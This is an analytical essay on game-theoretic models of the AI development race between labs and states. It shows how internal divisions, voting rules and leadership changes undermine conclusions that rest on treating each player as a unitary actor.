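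Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that officials in Beijing realised divisions within the American administration were driving the latest curbs. This gave them a reason to protect their relationship with the president, she said, and she thought they should now negotiate with the friendlier parts of his team. Putnam described the same tactic when he wrote that a negotiator may find silent allies at the other side's domestic table. Garcia Herrero is an outside observer, and Beijing could welcome Trump warmly without seeing his administration as divided. But if she is right, China's leaders do not treat their main rival as a unitary actor, and a race model that assumes they do will mispredict how they respond to American policy.

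## Which conclusions of AI race models depend on the assumption

Some conclusions of a race model with unitary players can still be correct when the real players are divided, because they depend on only a small part of how each player ranks outcomes. Others require each player to have a full set of utilities that stays the same for years.

### Teams and countries as players

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

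Each team maximises expected utility. Its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. Suppose there are n teams, all at safety level s, and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If μ/(e × n) is above 1, the teams choose total safety.

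With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. That advice relies heavily on the assumption that a merged team acts as one. In the model, merging two of the five teams lowers the chance of disaster to 75 per cent because one team now chooses a safety level instead of two. If the merged company keeps both research groups, and each cuts corners to get its own model released, there may still be five competitors.

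Their most surprising result, that information makes the race more dangerous, also depends on treating each team as a unitary actor. If two teams each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. This assumes that the people who choose a team's safety level know everything the team knows. If a lab's researchers never told its managers how far behind the lab was, it would behave like a team without that information.

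In later models, the players are usually countries. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, model states as rational agents whose utility functions put survival first. They argue that racing to build superintelligence risks a war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and the end of liberal democracy in the country that wins. Each state would therefore rather hold back if its rival does. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint alone 0.

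Whether this example has two equilibria depends only on the order of those numbers, but the amount of trust needed depends on their size. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back has an expected value of 10q and racing has one of 2q + (1 − q), so the state holds back if q is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the order would be the same, but q would have to be above 1/2.

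The danger to democracy is hard to represent in a model that treats the state as a unitary actor. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled a superintelligent system, perhaps in one company, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. If those people also decide whether to race, they may prefer to be the only ones racing, whatever the effect on the state. The argument for restraint then works only if someone else can overrule them.

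*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models two players, the United States and China. In the simplest version, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the competition worse. Adding risks to the model that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

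Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are the most explicit about what such models leave out. They treat nations as rational actors but list "nested games" among their model's limitations, because a nation's policy comes from many people playing games of their own. For instance, an American party that wants to keep the presidency may favour short-term decisions that conflict with the country's long-term interest. They leave nested games for future work.

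### How an aggregation rule can decide the game

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and when in a coordination game. They recognise that states, firms and researchers are in several overlapping races, but in their model each country guides its firms.

Each country develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

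When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it costs c. When the rival accelerates, both countries pay c anyway, so accelerating is always better. Each country would also rather have both at the baseline than both accelerating, because that saves c. There are therefore two cases:

- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
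- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is less than c, they are in a coordination game.

Disagreement inside a country can decide which game it is in. For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that accelerating against a slower rival is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. Suppose three blocs in the country accept these numbers but put c at 1, 1.5 and 6.

| Whose estimate | c | Accelerate alone | Both baseline | Both accelerate | Baseline alone |
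|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Bloc 2 (the median) | 1.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bloc 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| The mean | 2.83 | 5.17 | 6 | 3.17 | 1.17 |

If the country's blocs vote, the country follows the median bloc and is in a prisoner's dilemma. With the same payoffs and opinions, the country is in a coordination game if it averages the blocs' estimates instead.

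The country has coherent preferences under either rule. Every payoff is linear in c, so the majority ranks all the options, including gambles, as the median bloc does. In the same way, the owners who differed in their concern for others ranked policies as the middle owner did. Payoffs are also linear in enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so the same result holds there. Suppose two labs each have blocs with enmities of 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and μ is 1. The chance of disaster is 17 per cent if each lab decides by vote and 25 per cent if each averages its blocs' enmities.

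Choosing the wrong rule can lead to bad policy advice. A treaty with good inspections may be enough in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs penalties. If one country decides by voting and the other by averaging, the voting country accelerates whatever the other does, and the other then accelerates too.

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, and users can indeed supply their own numbers. But choosing a single c for a country with divided opinions requires deciding whose opinions count. The paper's suggested extensions include countries that assess the risk differently from each other, and private firms as extra players, but not disagreement within a government.

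Roussel and colleagues have a richer model with the same difficulty. One state may be ahead of the other, and each either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses. The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. There are four possible results:

- Both states race.
- Both pause.
- Both want to do whatever the other does.
- The leading state pauses while the one behind races.

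Suppose two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure how much capability a win would take (in the model's notation, W = 1 and σ = 0.1). The paper's formulas then imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a coordination game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If a state's three blocs have C values of 1, 1.5 and 6, the median (1.5) again leads to a race, while the mean (about 2.8) leads to a coordination game.

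The paper's more hopeful conclusion, that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, rests on evidence that C is rising, including expert statements, government action, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity. Roussel and colleagues concede that public concern does not necessarily change policy, but cite official measures such as President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump has since revoked that order, so the evidence that many Americans are worried is stronger than the evidence that the American government's C has risen. A poll can measure the average citizen's estimate, but the country will act on that estimate only if its institutions adopt it.

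### What a majority cycle changes

A cycle causes different problems. From the point of view of one lab in a two-lab race, call the outcomes T (it races alone), R (both restrain themselves), P (both race) and S (it restrains itself alone). As an illustration, suppose the lab has three blocs with one vote each:

- Bloc 1 mainly wants to win, and ranks them T, R, P, S.
- Bloc 2 wants restraint, but if the lab is going to race, it would rather have a competitor than see one company gain all the power. It ranks them R, P, T, S.
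- Bloc 3 thinks fast progress is good for everyone and competition makes it faster. It ranks them P, T, R, S.

| Choice | Majority's preference | Blocs in favour |
|---|---|---|
| T or R | T | 1 and 3 |
| P or S | P | all three |
| R or P | R | 1 and 2 |
| P or T | P | 2 and 3 |

Majorities in the lab prefer racing alone (T) to mutual restraint (R), mutual restraint to both sides racing (P), and both sides racing to racing alone, so no utility function can represent the lab's preferences. A modeller who wrongly treated the lab as a unitary actor in a prisoner's dilemma would still correctly predict that it races in a single round. Racing is its best reply whether or not the rival races. The preference for P over T doesn't change this, because the lab races in both outcomes and only the rival's choice determines which one occurs.

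(This cycle cannot arise in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Anyone who accepts its assumptions ranks T above P, because racing alone gives a better chance of winning at the same risk. A cycle needs members who care about something the model leaves out, such as monopoly.)

The cycle matters once the rival tries to deter the lab. The usual threat is to race if the lab does, which turns T into P. Most of this lab would prefer P to T, but most of it would also prefer R to P.

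Whether the threat works therefore depends on whether the lab's members vote on single steps or whole plans. If they vote each round and consider only the next step, they move from R to T, welcome the rival's response that takes them to P, and then want to return to R. If they vote on whole plans, they compare permanent restraint with one round at T followed by P in every later round. Bloc 2 always prefers restraint and bloc 3 always prefers to race, so bloc 1's vote decides the outcome.

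Suppose bloc 1 values T, R and P at 3, 2 and 1, and multiplies the value of each later round by d. Restraint is worth 2/(1 − d) to it, and racing is worth 3 + d/(1 − d), so the bloc votes for restraint if d is above one half. A rival that knew only how majorities rank the four outcomes could not work out how bloc 1 would vote.

Even a lab with a transitive ranking may not behave like a single player. Suppose another lab has three blocs, each with preferences that match a different one of the three standard games: chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game. The table gives invented values for how much each bloc gains if the lab races instead of restraining itself.

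| Bloc | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races | If both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | +1 | −5 | −2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Coordination game | −5 | +1 | −2 |
| Majority's choice | race | race | restraint |

The majority's ranking is T, R, P, S, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a majority votes to race if the lab knows what the rival will do, whether the rival races or holds back. But a majority votes for restraint if the chance that the rival holds back is between one in six and five in six. An individual who maximises expected utility could never prefer racing in both certain cases and restraint when unsure.

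The reversal happens because a different pair of blocs favours racing in each case, while the remaining bloc strongly opposes it. In the lab with the cycle, blocs 1 and 3 favour racing in both cases, so uncertainty about the rival doesn't affect the vote. A modeller who calls racing a dominant strategy for a divided lab should check that the same majority supports it against every move by the rival. This check matters for most race models because their players usually choose without knowing the rival's move.

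### Threats that have to last

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. The probability that neither develops it in a given round is p. In one version, both countries keep to the baseline until either accelerates, after which both accelerate in every later round.

The calculation includes what each country earns from AI along the way. If those earnings are the same whatever the countries do, the agreement holds when c is greater than (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). A country that breaks the agreement gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in that round, but it makes the shared cost certain. With the earlier numbers and p at 0.9, the threshold falls from 2 to 0.2, so all three blocs, including the one that puts c at 1, would keep the agreement.

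This assumes that the people who make the agreement stay in charge. Suppose instead that after each round, with probability r, new leaders take over in one country and both countries then race. The present leaders still care about what happens after they leave. The threshold becomes (1 − p(1 − r)) × 2.

| Chance of a change of leaders each round | c needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
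| 50% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2 |

If the chance of a change is 50 per cent, the bloc that puts c at 1 would break the agreement immediately, even though its own preferences are stable. If a change is certain, the threshold is the same as in a single round. Instability within a country therefore removes the benefit that repeated play was supposed to bring, and it also affects the rival's choice. The United States would need to account for a change of leaders in Beijing, and China for the next American election.

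### Equilibrium without a preference ordering

A game can have an equilibrium even if its players lack complete, transitive preferences. The economists Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein proved this in 1975, in *Equilibrium in Abstract Economies Without Ordered Preferences*. An equilibrium is then a combination of actions in which no player has an available action that it prefers to its own. Their theorem has three main conditions:

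- Each player's set of actions is closed, bounded and convex, which means that the player can also choose any mixture of two available actions.
- Preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in anyone's action never undoes a strict preference.
- No action is a mixture of actions that the player prefers to it.

A lab that decides by majority vote meets the last condition if its members have single-peaked preferences over a single issue, such as speed. If the current policy isn't the one the median member prefers, a majority will support moves only in the direction of the median member's choice, so all the policies that a majority prefers to the current one are on the same side of it.

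With two issues, the condition can fail. In the earlier lab, the blocs' ideal combinations of speed and openness are (0,0), (4,0) and (2,3). Different majorities prefer (2,0), (1,1.5) and (3,1.5) to the policy (2,1), which is the average of those three policies. The theorem therefore does not apply to such a lab. The lab has no best reply, because every policy it could adopt loses a majority vote to some other policy.

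Incomplete preferences cause less trouble. Sophie Bade showed in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Preferences* (2005) that an analyst can find the equilibria of a game whose players have incomplete preferences by completing those preferences in every possible way and combining the equilibria of the resulting games.

Suppose a country prefers one action to another only when all its blocs do, and the blocs put c at 1, 1.5 and 6 as before. All three want to accelerate if the rival accelerates. If the rival keeps to the baseline, the first two blocs want to accelerate and the third does not, so the country has no preference. With two such countries, it is an equilibrium for both to accelerate, and also for both to keep to the baseline.

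The analyst then knows which outcomes are possible but not which will happen. If a change of policy needs every bloc's consent, the outcome depends on where the countries start. Two countries at the baseline stay there because the third bloc in each vetoes acceleration, and two countries that are already accelerating continue because no bloc wants its country to slow down alone. Vetoes make early restraint easier to keep but do not help end a race that has already begun.

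### Models that look inside the player

Other models give a group's leader coherent preferences but allow them to differ from the group's. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli call a leader biased if her share of a war's gains differs from her share of its costs and risks. If neither leader is biased and the countries can make binding agreements, one country can always pay the other enough to avoid a war. If the bias is strong enough, there may be no payment that would prevent one.

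To add the same idea to RAND's condition, let b be a leader's share of the gains from winning divided by her share of the risk. With a rival at the baseline, she accelerates if b × (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. In the example, where the gain is 2, even a leader who puts c at 6 will accelerate if b is above 3. A founder with a large shareholding may well have a b that high, because she would gain far more than most people from winning, while a catastrophe would harm her about as much as anyone else.

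A country with such a leader still has a single chooser with consistent preferences, so dominance, equilibrium and thresholds still apply. But the gains from cooperation in the model are now the leader's, and her country may want an agreement that she refuses. Replacing her could also do more to stop a race than any treaty. However, Jackson and Morelli found that when payments are possible, at least one country will choose a biased leader, because she is in a stronger bargaining position. Two-level games instead separate the leader who negotiates from the people at home who must approve the result.

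In *Games Played by Teams of Players* (2022), Jeongbin Kim, Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Zeidel model the opposite case, in which teammates all receive the same payoff but disagree about how good each action is. Each member's private estimates are correct on average but contain random errors, and a collective choice rule such as majority voting turns them into a decision. Kim and colleagues identify conditions under which large teams play approximately as ordinary game theory predicts.

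Suppose each member of a group has a 60 per cent chance of identifying the better of two actions. A majority vote among three members is right 65 per cent of the time, and a vote among 25 is right about 85 per cent of the time. This gain in accuracy is the best theoretical support for treating a large lab as a unitary actor, but it depends on two assumptions that labs often violate. Members must share a payoff, which a safety team and a sales team may not, and their errors must be independent. If all 25 have read the same misleading test report, they may do no better than one person.

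Evolutionary models don't assume that developers have preferences. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a population of developers who each follow a fixed rule, such as always or never taking precautions. Developers tend to copy those who earn more, so profitable rules spread. If someone can win the race soon, developers who ignore safety come to dominate even though society would be better off if they took precautions, but this happens only at some levels of risk. When the race is long, society can benefit from more risk-taking.

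These results don't require a lab to have a coherent ranking, because its members' opinions affect only which rule it follows. But they do require labs to copy successful rivals often enough for successful rules to spread and unsuccessful ones to disappear. They therefore face the same objections as the selection argument, which are that there are few leading labs and that those in broadly similar positions acted differently in 2026.

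### Role-play exercises

Researchers can also put several people inside each player and watch what they do. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game with eight roles:

- the presidents of the United States and China, each with a defence chief
- the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent, each with the head of the company's AI lab.

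A race model with one player per organisation would have four players here and could represent only alliances between whole organisations. Participants also formed coalitions between members of different organisations, such as the heads of rival AI labs. Avin and colleagues found that some of these coalitions were stable. If the same happened in reality, two labs might coordinate on safety even though a model of their chief executives' preferences predicted a race.

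There is some evidence that this method predicts decisions better than solitary thought. Avin and colleagues cite research in which both experts and novices forecast the results of conflicts very poorly when they imagined the other side's position. Groups who acted out the roles and argued with each other did much better. They also cite a 1961 experiment in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the job they were told to imagine they had. If that applies to labs, a safety team and a sales team may estimate c differently just because of their jobs, and hiring people with similar views would not remove the disagreement.

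A larger set of observations comes from a later version of the game, Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators noticed in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with two or three people to a team.

In most of the games, governments raced through companies by funding or backing them. In a large minority, governments came to race each other directly, which often required nationalising companies. Abraham and colleagues assume from the start that countries guide their firms, but in these games that guidance could develop during the race. Elections also disrupted the United States' long-term strategy, while China was generally more consistent. This fits the calculation about changes of leadership, in which one unstable country is enough to weaken an agreement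 for both.

Technology companies in the games stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. This is a reason not to rely on what a company tells regulators when inferring how it ranks safety. It is not evidence of internal division, because a unitary company with something to hide would behave the same way.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many of the players' actions, and later interpreted their own experience. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Many participants worked in AI or were training to, so they may have been more alert to its risks than most officials. The later version gave each team its own victory conditions, so teammates had less reason to disagree than real colleagues do. The earlier game, with separate named roles, is better suited to studying divided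 organisations, but its designers had run it only a few times when they described it.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises concentrate on one government. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, while another person acts as national security adviser. They must recommend a response to a crisis that is also a step towards much more powerful AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises that used a single scenario.

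Repeating a crisis scenario with different groups of officials is a direct way to test the unitary-actor assumption. If the groups usually recommend the same response, a modeller can safely give the government one set of preferences for decisions of that kind. If their recommendations vary widely, the modeller needs to account for which officials take part in the decision.

### What each conclusion requires

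The table uses T, R, P and S as before. The later rows generally demand more of a player's preferences than the earlier ones.

| Conclusion | What it requires of each player | How internal disagreement can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is the dominant strategy | It prefers T to R and P to S. If it is unsure what the rival will do, the same majority must favour racing in both cases, or it must maximise expected utility | Members who each fear a different outcome can vote for restraint when they are unsure |
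| An equilibrium exists | It has at least one unbeaten reply to each combination of rivals' actions. Acyclic preferences ensure this when there are only a few options with certain results | A cycle among its replies leaves it with no best reply, and a veto may leave it with several |
| Both sides gain from cooperation | It prefers R to P, and its preferences do not lead from P back to R through T | A leader may gain from a race that harms everyone else, or a majority may want the agreement and then want to break it |
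| Threats sustain restraint, as in the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues | It has numerical utilities for whole sequences of outcomes, with the same preferences and patience in every round | New leaders may abandon the agreement, and a majority may welcome the punishment |
| Cooperation begins at a numerical threshold, as in Roussel and colleagues | It maximises expected utility, with one estimate of each cost and probability | The median and the mean of its members' estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold |
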